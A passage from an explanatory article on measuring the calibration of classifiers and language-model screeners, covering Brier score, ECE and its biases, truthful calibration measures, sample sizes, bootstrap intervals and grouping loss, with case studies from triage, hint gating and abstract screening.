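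Real forecasts show the same pattern. For the solar flares, Dimitriadis and colleagues report miscalibration of 0.007 and discrimination of 0.035 for the Korean forecast, and 0.034 and 0.052 for the Dublin one. Without miscalibration, the Dublin forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.16 and the Korean one about 0.18, reversing their order. For rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, the European weather centre's ensemble system had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. It discriminated better than two of its three rivals, but its miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed this advantage.

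The method fits the curve to the same outcomes it then uses for scoring, so even a calibrated model usually shows some miscalibration in a small sample. The figure of 0.066 from five messages is therefore not useful evidence about a model. The method also assumes a rising curve. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results when this assumption fails.

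### Draw a reliability diagram with counts

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise, and a point below the diagonal means the stated probability was too high. The diagram should show how many cases each point is based on, because a frequency based on 40 messages is much less certain than one based on 600. The points for S are below, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small counts.

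| Stated probability | Messages | Urgent messages expected | Urgent messages found | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 600 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 3.0 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| 0.98 | 60 | 58.8 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 40 | 40.0 | 37 | 0.925 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| All | 1,000 | 102.4 | 100 | 0.10 | |

All four stated probabilities lie outside their intervals, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

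The bottom row shows why comparing the average prediction with the base rate is a weak test. S's mean prediction of 0.102 almost matches the base rate of 0.100 because two errors nearly cancel. S's probabilities add up to 3.6 urgent messages among the 900 with low scores, where there were 30, and 98.8 among the 100 with high scores, where there were 70.

With continuous scores, someone has to choose the bins, and the choice can change the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for another of the Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different results from the same 86 days. Their own version plots the isotonic curve, so the user has no bins to choose. They also add a band that shows how far a calibrated model's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance. To make the band, a program treats the stated probabilities as true, draws random outcomes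 from them and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the curves form the band.

### Treat expected calibration error with suspicion

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Sort the cases into bins, take the gap between mean prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |oₖ − p̄ₖ|

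where p̄ₖ is the mean prediction in bin k. L's ECE is 0. S's is 0.055 with ten equal bins, and also with a separate bin for each of its four scores.

Those two figures for S agree only by luck, because S's errors within each bin all have the same sign and so don't cancel. With a single bin, S's ECE would be 0.002, the gap between its mean prediction and the base rate. Errors can cancel in narrow bins too, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives half its cases 0.62 and half 0.68, and the observed frequencies are 0.80 and 0.50. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the mean prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, it is 0.18. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a 2022 review's criticism that the free choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results".

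Small samples bias ECE upwards because the formula uses absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 cases, spread evenly over ten bins, has an average ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 cases, the average is about 0.02. Comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes is therefore unfair to the model with the smaller set. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias is largest for the best-calibrated models. With 200 cases, an estimated ECE of 0.12 could correspond to a true calibration error of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the scores were distributed.

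ECE also means different things in different publications. Many developers calculate it for the top option, comparing the probability of the model's most likely answer with how often that answer is right. A screener needs it for P(yes), the probability that the case is positive. Suppose a model gives half the messages a 0.3 probability of being urgent and the other half 0.7, but only 20% of the first half and 60% of the second are urgent. Every probability is too high by 0.10, so the ECE for P(yes) is 0.10. The top option is "no" for the first half and "yes" for the second, with a probability of 0.7 each time. It is right for 80% of the first half and 60% of the second, which averages 70%, so the ECE for the top option is 0.

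Better estimators exist, but none is accurate in every case. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show this in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* for the squared calibration error and a model whose scores fill an interval around 0.5. For any estimator and any sample size, there is a population in which the estimate is off by at least 0.125 on average. In the difficult cases, the true frequencies change abruptly between neighbouring scores, which is rare in practice.

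Their own estimator needs no bins. It sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus probability) by the next case's error, and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average to zero. Where its probabilities are consistently too high or too low, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, so the average is positive. For example, among the messages that S gave 0.98, the mean error is −0.43 and the average product would be about 0.18. The estimate's expected value never exceeds the true squared error.

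Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the ordinary, unsquared calibration error differently. They fit a correction to the model's probabilities on one part of the data, then measure how much it helps on the rest, using a scoring rule designed for this. An imperfect correction finds only some of the error, so the expected result is a lower bound. A large value is therefore good evidence that the model is miscalibrated, but a small value doesn't show that it is well calibrated.

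### Calibration errors that a forecaster cannot game

A forecaster can lower its ECE by giving less information. Replacing all of S's probabilities with their mean, 0.102, would cut its ECE from 0.055 to 0.002 but raise its Brier score from 0.058 to 0.090. Sampling noise can also give a calibrated forecaster a higher ECE than one that assigns every message the same probability. On fresh random samples of 1,000 messages, with a bin for each of its scores, L would have an average ECE of about 0.011 because of noise in its four groups. The base-rate program, which has only one group, would average about 0.008.

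*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a more extreme example. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE is calculated without bins, so each distinct probability is its own group. A forecaster who gives these true probabilities gets an ECE of at least 1/3, because every group contains one case with an outcome of 0 or 1, while a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Bins reduce this problem but do not remove it. The paper also shows that a constant forecast equal to the average prediction did at least as well as the true probabilities on every calibration measure known at the time.

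They call a measure truthful if a forecaster minimises its expected value by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a measure of calibration, since it stays well above zero for a calibrated model however large the sample. Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that is truthful and also approaches zero for calibrated models alone. It works as follows:

1. Draw a cut-off at random between 0 and 1 and divide the cases into those with probabilities below it and those at or above it.
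2. In each of the two bins, add up the differences between probability and outcome, and square the sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

The proof uses the fact that variances of independent outcomes add up. If the forecaster reports the true probabilities, the expected square in a bin is the sum of p(1 − p) over its cases. The total over both bins is therefore the same wherever the cut-off falls, so the forecaster can't improve it by moving cases between bins. The usual squared form of binned ECE divides each bin's square by the number of cases in the bin. This reduces the penalty for large bins, so a forecaster can lower the expected total by putting all cases in one bin.

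On fresh samples of 1,000 messages, the average value of this measure would be about 0.00005 for L, 0.00009 for the base-rate program, which never reads the messages, and 0.0015 for S. L now scores better than the base-rate program. The values shrink as the sample grows, so they are comparable only between models tested on the same number of cases.

The guarantee holds only if the outcomes are independent of one another and the forecaster submits all forecasts before seeing any outcome. Outcomes may not be independent at a clinic during an outbreak, or when one patient sends several messages about the same complaint.

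Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to more than two options in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. They tested nine image classifiers on pictures from 100 categories, after a simple recalibration, which uses labelled cases to map a model's scores to better probabilities. Changing only the number of bins could reverse the relation between calibration and accuracy under the standard top-option error, but not under the truthful errors. Lu and colleagues limit their claim about the order of models to models that are already nearly calibrated. They warn that it may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, whose probabilities can be far off. Many of the models a clinic would consider have had such training, so the Brier score and log loss should still decide the comparison.

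### Collect enough positive cases

A test set large enough to estimate AUROC can still be too small to assess calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024). They made the model perfectly calibrated and gave each study 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. At a predicted probability of 0.9, the frequency estimated by the calibration curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the studies. For predictions below 0.05, it ranged from about 0 to 0.3.

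Larger samples narrowed the spread:

| Patients | Positive cases | Spread of the curves in most regions |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 positive cases and preferably 200 or more, as Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommended after resampling a large medical dataset. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how the model's scores are spread. They settled on 949 patients for the covid-19 model, although measuring AUROC alone would have required 347.

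The larger number came from the calibration slope, which describes how the log odds of the outcome change with the model's predicted log odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the probabilities are too extreme. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found a wider gap for a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. It took 85 positive cases to get an AUROC interval 0.1 wide and 531 to get a slope interval 0.2 wide.

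The clinic's 1,000 messages include 100 urgent ones, the minimum under the old rule. At a base rate of 10%, a doctor would have to read about 4,000 messages to find 400 urgent ones. If that is too expensive, the clinic can concentrate on messages with scores near its intended threshold, where Riley and colleagues say precision matters most. Estimating a frequency p to within ±d with 95% confidence takes about 3.84 × p(1 − p)/d² cases. For a frequency of 0.10 and a margin of 0.03, that is about 384 messages with scores near the threshold.

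### Put an interval on every figure

A bootstrap gives an interval for almost any measure. A program draws 1,000 messages at random with replacement from the 1,000 test messages, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the measure on this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the Brier score, this would give about 0.044 to 0.073 for S and 0.040 to 0.061 for L.

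The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle the comparison, because both models scored the same messages, and a message that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The program should therefore draw whole cases, keeping each message with its outcome and both models' probabilities, and calculate the difference between the two Brier scores in every draw. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, L's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

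A whole case may include several messages. If some patients wrote five times, the program should draw patients and include all of each drawn patient's messages, because treating the messages as independent would make the interval too narrow. The same applies when a model answers several questions about one message.

Bootstrapping does not remove the upward bias of ECE. Each redrawn sample keeps the noise of the original test set and adds more, so the bootstrap values tend to be even higher than the first estimate. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the squared version of ECE from an estimator that corrects for this bias.

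## Small models tested on both labels and probabilities

Models S and L are invented, but researchers have found real models that do well on labels and poorly on probabilities, or the reverse. In one case, the gap between the two is far too large to be chance, but several other gaps come from small tests and might disappear in larger ones.

### The best ordering with the worst probabilities

The clearest case comes from *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026), which studies an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally shows its user a short hint, such as a name they are trying to remember. At each pause, a small model called a gate decides whether to offer a hint. Talukder and Haque measured the ordering and calibration of eight trained gates on 28,058 pauses from 866 dialogues, where about 12% of the pauses called for a hint. They set each gate's threshold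 to the value with the highest F1 on separate dialogues.

| Gate | F1 | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, "ASL" training | 0.811 | 0.890 | 0.304 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.800 | 0.888 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.785 | 0.864 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.760 | 0.842 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| RoBERTa-large, LoRA training, short input | 0.746 | 0.815 | 0.092 | 0.060 |
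| RoBERTa-large, LoRA training, long input | 0.748 | 0.813 | 0.098 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.721 | 0.778 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The ASL gate is first on F1 and AUPRC and last on ECE and the Brier score. Its Brier score is worse than the 0.105 that a program would get by ignoring the conversation and giving every pause a probability of 0.12. Gemma-3-1B has the best Brier score, although four other gates rank the pauses better.

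The ASL gate's probabilities are mostly too high. Its ECE is 0.304, and probabilities that are too low can account for at most 0.12 of that, because the observed frequencies average 0.12. At least 0.18 must therefore come from probabilities that are too high.

Sampling error can't explain a gap this large on 28,058 pauses. The ASL gate's lead in ordering is much less certain. It is only 0.002 ahead of Llama-3.2-1B on AUPRC and 0.011 ahead on F1, and Talukder and Haque found a difference of 0.007 in F1 between two training runs of the same gate. A developer who chose Llama would get almost the same ordering and cut the Brier score by nearly two thirds.

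In machine learning, "ASL" usually stands for asymmetric loss, a training penalty for data with few positives, but Talukder and Haque do not spell it out. They describe their recipe as focal loss combined with full fine-tuning. Focal loss shrinks the penalty on cases the model already gets right, so training concentrates on the hard ones. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the model, whereas LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

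Something in the ASL recipe probably causes the bad probabilities. The same RoBERTa model trained with LoRA, with the same input length and number of passes through the data, has an ECE of 0.092. But the loss and the extent of fine-tuning changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Talukder and Haque also compared focal loss with ordinary log loss in two LoRA gates, but they reported only F1. Focal loss is a plausible cause because it is not a proper scoring rule, but the experiments don't establish that it is the cause.

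The other seven gates have much more similar rankings on the two measures. Their order is the same, except that Gemma-3-1B moves from fourth on AUPRC to first on the Brier score.

The gates also need very different probability thresholds. To limit false alarms to 2% of the pauses that need no hint, a user would set the threshold at 0.205 for Gemma-3-270M and at 0.725 for SmolLM2-360M. In the worst case, running Gemma-3-270M at another gate's threshold lowered its F1 by 28 points out of 100.

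A language model generated the labels for these dialogues, so they mark pauses where it predicted a hint would help. Talukder and Haque also trained a gate on recordings of real meetings but reported no calibration figures for it. That gate's AUROC was 0.835, barely above the 0.829 of a simple model that used eleven facts about turn-taking.

### Similar accuracy, different confidence

The gates were trained for a single task. Deußer and colleagues tested how well Jev, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B decide without such training, using 37 public datasets. They wrote one question template per dataset and did not change it after a small trial. Gemma, with 8 billion parameters, is the smaller of the two open models, and Jev's size is not public.

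Gemma was strongly overconfident. On the multiple-choice datasets, its top option had an average probability of 0.936 but was right only 72.8% of the time. The difference, 0.208, equals Gemma's ECE on these questions, so almost all of its calibration error came from overconfidence. The ECE was 0.063 for Qwen and 0.028 for Jev.

Gemma also made more mistakes than the other two, which accounts for some of its higher ECE but not all of it. One dataset asks which of six emotions a short text expresses, and there the three models had almost the same accuracy:

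| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 58.5% | 0.279 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.1% | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 56.9% | 0.401 |

Qwen and Gemma are 0.2 percentage points apart on accuracy, but Gemma's ECE is 0.15 higher. The labels come from hashtags and are noisy, which limits the accuracy of any model on this dataset. A well-calibrated model would give lower probabilities to account for this noise.

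Gemma's confidence is also less useful for deciding which answers a person should check. ANLI is a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether a statement follows from a passage. In the half of its ANLI answers where each model was most confident, Qwen got 88.0% right, Jev 86.9%, and Gemma 63.2%.

### Good ordering with poor labels

One of the 37 datasets, with only 116 cases, tests for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. Jev's AUROC was 0.982, but at a threshold of 0.5 its recall was only 50% and its accuracy was 74.1%, with no false alarms. It therefore flagged 30 of the 60 attacks and none of the 56 harmless texts.

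Many of the missed attacks scored higher than the harmless texts but below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them with few false alarms. With only 60 attacks, the 95% interval for the recall runs from about 38% to 62%. Even 62% is far below what a buyer would expect from the AUROC.

Jev's probabilities were slightly too low overall on single yes/no questions. Across eight datasets of these questions, they averaged 0.465, while 51.8% of the answers were yes. When Deußer and colleagues asked separate yes/no questions about many labels at once, the probabilities were too high, averaging 0.209 when only 4.1% of the labels applied.

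One such dataset covers eight kinds of unfair clause in online terms of service. Jev's average AUROC was 0.994, but its F1, pooled over all eight kinds, was 0.50 at the default threshold of 0.5. Choosing thresholds on 1,000 training examples raised Jev's F1 to 0.75 and Qwen's from 0.58 to 0.76, so most of Qwen's lead came from the default threshold.

The contents of a prompt can also shift scores across the threshold. *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) tested language models on data from 284 adults in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early-stage chronic kidney disease. The prompts listed facts such as age, blood pressure history and diabetes, and some also included labelled examples of other patients. The researchers took the probability from the answer tokens.

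Qwen-3-8B's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of sick and healthy people it labels correctly, fell from 0.81 with four examples to 0.71 with eight. Recall fell from 87% to 51%. The AUROC and Brier score hardly changed, going from 0.867 to 0.877 and from 0.154 to 0.161, respectively. The model still ranked sick people above healthy people about as well, but many sick people's scores fell below 0.5. These figures are averages over five random draws of examples and test patients. Each test group had about 57 people, and the results varied widely between draws.

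### Rare positives make accuracy and ECE look good

A model can have a low ECE without finding any positives, as Qwen did on another of the 37 datasets. The task is to decide whether a clause in German consumer terms is void under German law. Of 755 clauses, 37 are void. Qwen gave none of the clauses a probability of 0.5 or more, so its F1 was 0 and its accuracy was 95.1%. Jev flagged some clauses as void and had an F1 of 0.20, but its ECE was 0.264, compared with 0.070 for Qwen.

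Jev's probabilities were clearly too high. Probabilities that were too low can account for at most 0.05 of its ECE, by the same reasoning as for the hint gate. Qwen's lower ECE doesn't show that its probabilities were informative, because a constant forecast of 5% would have an ECE near zero.

The difference in F1 also depended on the threshold. With a threshold chosen on training data, Qwen's F1 rose to 0.18, while Jev's stayed at 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.28). These results give little reason to prefer Jev's labels on this dataset, and neither model identified void clauses well enough for a lawyer to rely on it.

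Literature reviews have a similar imbalance, because most of the abstracts researchers screen are irrelevant. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, asked hosted language models to include or exclude each abstract and to write a confidence between 0 and 1. In one review, human reviewers had kept 71 of 7,741 papers, so a program that excluded everything would have been 99.1% accurate.

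| Model | Accuracy | Papers found, of 71 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 98.6% | 15 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4-fast | 97.4% | 31 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 37 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.4% | 57 | 0.48 |

The least accurate of these four models found the most papers, and all four had a very high ECE. In a smaller review of 821 abstracts, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash chose abstracts for full-text reading with almost the same accuracy, 81.7% and 81.8%, but the ECE was 0.05 for Sonnet and 0.28 for Gemini. Their labels also differed, with Sonnet finding 31% of the relevant abstracts and Gemini finding 73%.

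The calibration figures need caution. Godhwani and Benrimoh do not make clear whether they treated the confidence as the probability that the decision was right or the probability that the paper belonged in the review. Gemini's figures for the larger review are also inconsistent with each other. With such rare positives, a Brier score of 0.69 implies an ECE of at least about 0.66 under either interpretation, but the reported ECE is 0.47. The counts of papers found are more reliable because they do not depend on the calibration calculation.

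Godhwani and Benrimoh also had a second model check the first one's decisions, and averaged the two models' confidences. In the larger review, this reduced the Brier score for choosing abstracts for full-text reading from about 0.3 for each model alone to 0.08 or 0.09. But human reviewers had selected 659 of the 7,741 abstracts for that stage, so giving every abstract the same 8.5% probability would have produced a Brier score of 0.078. If the reported scores refer to selection for full-text reading, pairing the models only brought them close to that baseline.

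### Medical models change places between measures

Kidney screening gives a mild example of models changing places. Without labelled examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest balanced accuracy of five models, 0.730, compared with 0.742 for Llama-3-8B and 0.773 for GPT-4o-mini. But its Brier score was about 0.07 lower than Llama's and 0.04 lower than GPT-4o-mini's. (These differences follow from Kabir and Munira's comparisons of each model with an existing screening tool.)

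Gemma's last place could easily be due to chance, since a balanced accuracy from 284 people has a margin of error of about 0.05. The other two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B, ranked in the top two on both measures, so a buyer who used balanced accuracy alone would still have chosen a model with one of the two best Brier scores.

The measures diverge more clearly in a test close to the clinic's problem. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five hosted models on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Each model gave probabilities for four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend nonurgent care or recommend urgent care. The main test had 135 decision points from 62 cases, because information about a patient arrived in stages.

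| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0.564 | 60.0% | 0.632 | 0.241 |
| GPT Luna | 0.512 | 55.6% | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.510 | 57.0% | 0.630 | 0.133 |
| Jev | 0.461 | 53.3% | 0.610 | 0.226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 48.9% | 0.793 | 0.317 |
| Fixed forecast | 0.131 | 35.6% | 0.730 | 0.009 |

Macro-F1 is the average F1 across the four actions. The Brier score here is the sum over all four actions, so giving each action a probability of 0.25 would score 0.75. The fixed forecast gives every patient the same probabilities, which You and colleagues took from the frequencies of the four actions in other cases.

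Jev is fourth of the five models on macro-F1 but has the lowest Brier score. The fixed forecast has by far the lowest ECE, although it ignores what patients write. It always gives nonurgent care a probability of about 0.36, and nonurgent care was the right answer 36% of the time.

Jev's first place also depends on the scoring rule. Its log loss of 1.371 was worse than the fixed forecast's 1.347. A few confident mistakes may be enough to explain this reversal.

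The 62 cases are too few to establish that Jev's Brier score is really lower than DeepSeek's or Sol's, and You and colleagues gave no intervals for the differences between models. But they ran the same test on two other sets of cases, with 609 and 181 decision points. Jev had the lowest Brier score on both but ranked second and third on macro-F1. Its lead on the Brier score therefore looks more dependable than its fourth place on labels.

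They also asked the models whether each of 453 health conversations called for emergency care. Jev ranked second on macro-F1 (0.788 to Sol's 0.812) and first on the Brier score (0.299 to Sol's 0.306). The two models' 95% intervals overlap widely on macro-F1 and almost completely on the Brier score, so neither model is clearly better on either measure.

### Nearly the same labels from better and worse probabilities

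The triage study also includes a comparison within one model, which is cleaner than any comparison between different models. At 37 of the 135 decision points, the right action was to ask for more information, but Jev chose it at only 3 of those 37. You and colleagues then asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient to recommend care.

Jev answered this question in two formats with the same wording, once as a choice between two options and once as a yes/no question. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev identified 36 of the 37 points where information was missing with either format. It gave false alarms at 54 of the other 98 points with the two-option format and at 53 with the yes/no format. Threshold measures therefore show almost no difference between the formats.

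The Brier score was 0.276 for the two-option format and 0.215 for the yes/no format. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.035 to 0.091, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model, the patients and the wording were the same, so the answer format alone can change the quality of the probabilities while leaving nearly all the labels unchanged.

Neither format gave good probabilities. Always forecasting 27%, the frequency of missing information in other cases, gave a Brier score of 0.199. Without the separate question, Jev's probability for asking for more information scored about the same, 0.203, even though it reached 0.5 at only 1 of the 37 points. Adding the separate question greatly increased recall but didn't improve the Brier score.

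### Accuracy and calibration often improve together

Accuracy is still related to calibration. Across 22 multiple-choice datasets, Jev was generally better calibrated on those where it was more accurate. Deußer and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.83 between its accuracy and its ECE, where −1 would mean that a dataset with higher accuracy always had a lower ECE.

Higher accuracy lowers the maximum ECE that overconfidence can produce. When a model's top probabilities are too high throughout, its ECE equals its average top probability minus its accuracy, so it can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. On a set of school science questions, Jev was right 98.8% of the time, which limited the ECE from overconfidence to 0.012. Its actual ECE was 0.005. On the emotion dataset, where its accuracy was 58.5%, the limit was 0.415. Jev's average top probability was above its accuracy on 20 of the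 22 datasets, so this limit is relevant to most of them.

A buyer usually has to compare different models on the same task, which the correlation doesn't do because it covers only one model. In the published results, Jev and Qwen differ in both the main performance measure and ECE on 30 datasets. The model with the better main score also had the lower ECE on 23 of them.

However, four of the seven exceptions are among the six datasets on safety, moderation and legal text, which are the closest to screening. The other 24 datasets have only three exceptions. This count is rough because many of the differences are tiny, and where a dataset has several questions, the ECE covers only the first. Still, it suggests that accuracy may be a worse guide to calibration for rare or unusual cases than it appears to be on general benchmarks.

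A single dataset can also distort the average. Jev and Qwen have nearly the same mean ECE over 33 datasets, 0.074 and 0.075. Without the German contract clauses, the means would be 0.068 and 0.075.

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, ran a larger test of models that differ mainly in size. They trained decision models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on the same 13 million decisions and tested them on 307,900 others, covering general, medical, legal and financial text.

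| Measure | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Brier score | 0.224 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| Log loss | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.371 |
| ECE, all decisions together | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| ECE, average of the four domains | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Accuracy without the least confident 20% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 94.7% |

The largest model has the highest ECE when all decisions are pooled, but it scores best on both proper scoring rules. It is also best at ranking its errors below its correct decisions by confidence, even after Yan and Guo remove the advantage of making fewer errors.

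The smallest model's low overall ECE is misleading. The model was overconfident by 1.4 percentage points on general text and underconfident by 1.1 on medical and 2.0 on financial text, so its errors partly cancelled when the domains were pooled in the same bins. Averaging the ECEs of the four domains reverses the order, giving the largest model the lowest ECE.

Even an average over domains can hide a task with poor probabilities. The largest model had an overall ECE of 0.010, but its ECE was 0.226 on 3,151 decisions about products in a catalogue. Its accuracy on those decisions was 64.6%, below the middle model's 71.0%.

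The benchmark is large enough that the overall differences are not explained by which test cases happened to be chosen. But Yan and Guo trained each model only once and used a different training objective for the smallest one, so size may not account for all of the improvement.

### Comparing the gaps on one scale

The tasks have different base rates and numbers of options, so the table compares three of the tests by skill relative to a base-rate forecast instead of by raw Brier score.

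| Test | Cases | Leader on labels | Its Brier skill | Leader on Brier score | Its Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to show a hint | 28,058 | RoBERTa-large, ASL | −31% | Gemma-3-1B | 55% |
| Triage | 135 | GPT Sol | 13% | Jev | 16% |
| Emergency care | 453 | GPT Sol | 54% | Jev | 55% |

Only the first gap would clearly matter to a buyer. In the triage test, both models are only a little better than a forecast that ignores the patient. In the emergency-care test, both are much better than that, and the choice between them would make little difference to the probabilities.

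Comparing ECEs across the studies is harder. The triage and multiple-choice ECEs are based on the probability of the top option, while those for the hint gates and contract clauses are based on the probability of yes. The test sets also range from 116 cases to more than 300,000, and small test sets inflate ECE.

These studies do not show that small models generally have worse probabilities than large ones. The two largest hint gates, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, have about a billion parameters each, yet Llama's ECE is twice Gemma's. RoBERTa-large has the same number of original parameters under both training recipes, but one recipe results in three times the ECE of the other.

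## What makes a model's probabilities informative

Probabilities are informative if they are calibrated and also differ between cases with different risks. The base-rate forecast is calibrated, but it gives every case the same probability. The two versions of RoBERTa-large differ in calibration even though they are the same size, so a buyer has to look at how a developer trained a model and how the software gets probabilities from it.

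### The same score can hide different risks

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 200 messages about chest pain, and 100 of them turn out to be urgent. The model is calibrated on these messages, but no patient's risk is close to 0.5. Half the messages come from young patients with a cough, 10% of whom need urgent care, and half come from older patients whose pain starts with effort, 90% of whom do.

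Grouping loss is the variation in true risk among cases that get the same score. For the Brier score, it is the variance of those risks. The two groups here have true risks of 0.1 and 0.9, each 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. This accounts for the whole difference between the model's expected Brier score on these messages, 0.25, and the 0.09 that a model would score by giving each group its true risk.

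Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, start from this split of the expected score:

expected Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the reliability term from Murphy's split. Irreducible loss, 0.09 in the example, is the randomness that remains when the true risks are known. For a given set of messages, the total spread of true risk is fixed. Resolution is the part of that spread between groups of messages with different scores, and grouping loss is the part among messages with the same score. S's resolution is 0.0444 and L's is 0.0395, so L's grouping loss is about 0.005 higher than S's, although L is perfectly calibrated.

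A reliability diagram can't show grouping loss, because it plots only the average outcome at each score. Nobody can observe the true risk of a single message either. But Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound:

1. Take the cases with similar scores and divide them at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, let a decision tree find features that separate cases with high and low observed frequencies.
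3. In the second half, measure the observed frequency in each of the resulting groups.
4. Calculate the variance between the groups, then subtract corrections for sampling noise and for differences in score within the bin.

Suppose the clinic has found such a feature, breathlessness, in earlier data and applies it to the 80 messages that L gave 0.4875. Of the 40 messages that mention breathlessness, 30 are urgent, compared with 9 of the other 40. The variance between the two groups' urgent rates is 0.069, or 0.067 after the noise correction. At a threshold of 0.5, L labels all 80 messages no and makes 39 mistakes. Labeling the 40 messages that mention breathlessness as yes would reduce this to 19 and bring L's total from 72 mistakes to 52, fewer than S's 60.

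Grouping loss seems to be worst on unfamiliar material. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recognise five topics in questions from a public website. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics but did find it on five topics the model had not been trained on. Most of the 15 image classifiers they tested had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and other unusual renditions of objects, but little or none on ordinary photographs.

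Recalibration doesn't remove grouping loss, because it gives the same new score to everyone who had the same old one. The young patients and the older ones would still share a score.

The harm depends on the threshold. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out the most that grouping loss can cost once a model is calibrated. Write c for the observed frequency at a given score, t for the threshold and G for the grouping loss at that score. The extra cost per case, as a multiple of the cost of one false alarm plus one miss, is at most

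½ (√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

This limit is largest when c equals t. For the 200 patients, with a threshold of 0.5, it is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, or 0.4 if each kind of mistake counts as 1. The example reaches this limit because labelling everyone yes is wrong for 50% of the patients, while labels based on the true risks would be wrong for 10%. With a threshold of 0.05, the grouping loss would not make decisions worse, because every patient should get a yes.

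The same researchers tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. An estimate of this loss explained about half of the variation in how much decisions improved with further training, beyond the improvement from recalibration. Standard calibration errors, the Brier score and AUROC each explained at most a tenth of it.

A model can reduce grouping loss by dividing cases more finely, but this leaves less evidence about each group. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with decision trees. A tree that puts every case in one group has no calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.15. Another has a lower grouping loss, 0.12, but a calibration loss of 0.29, so its overall score is worse.

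### How the training loss shifts probabilities

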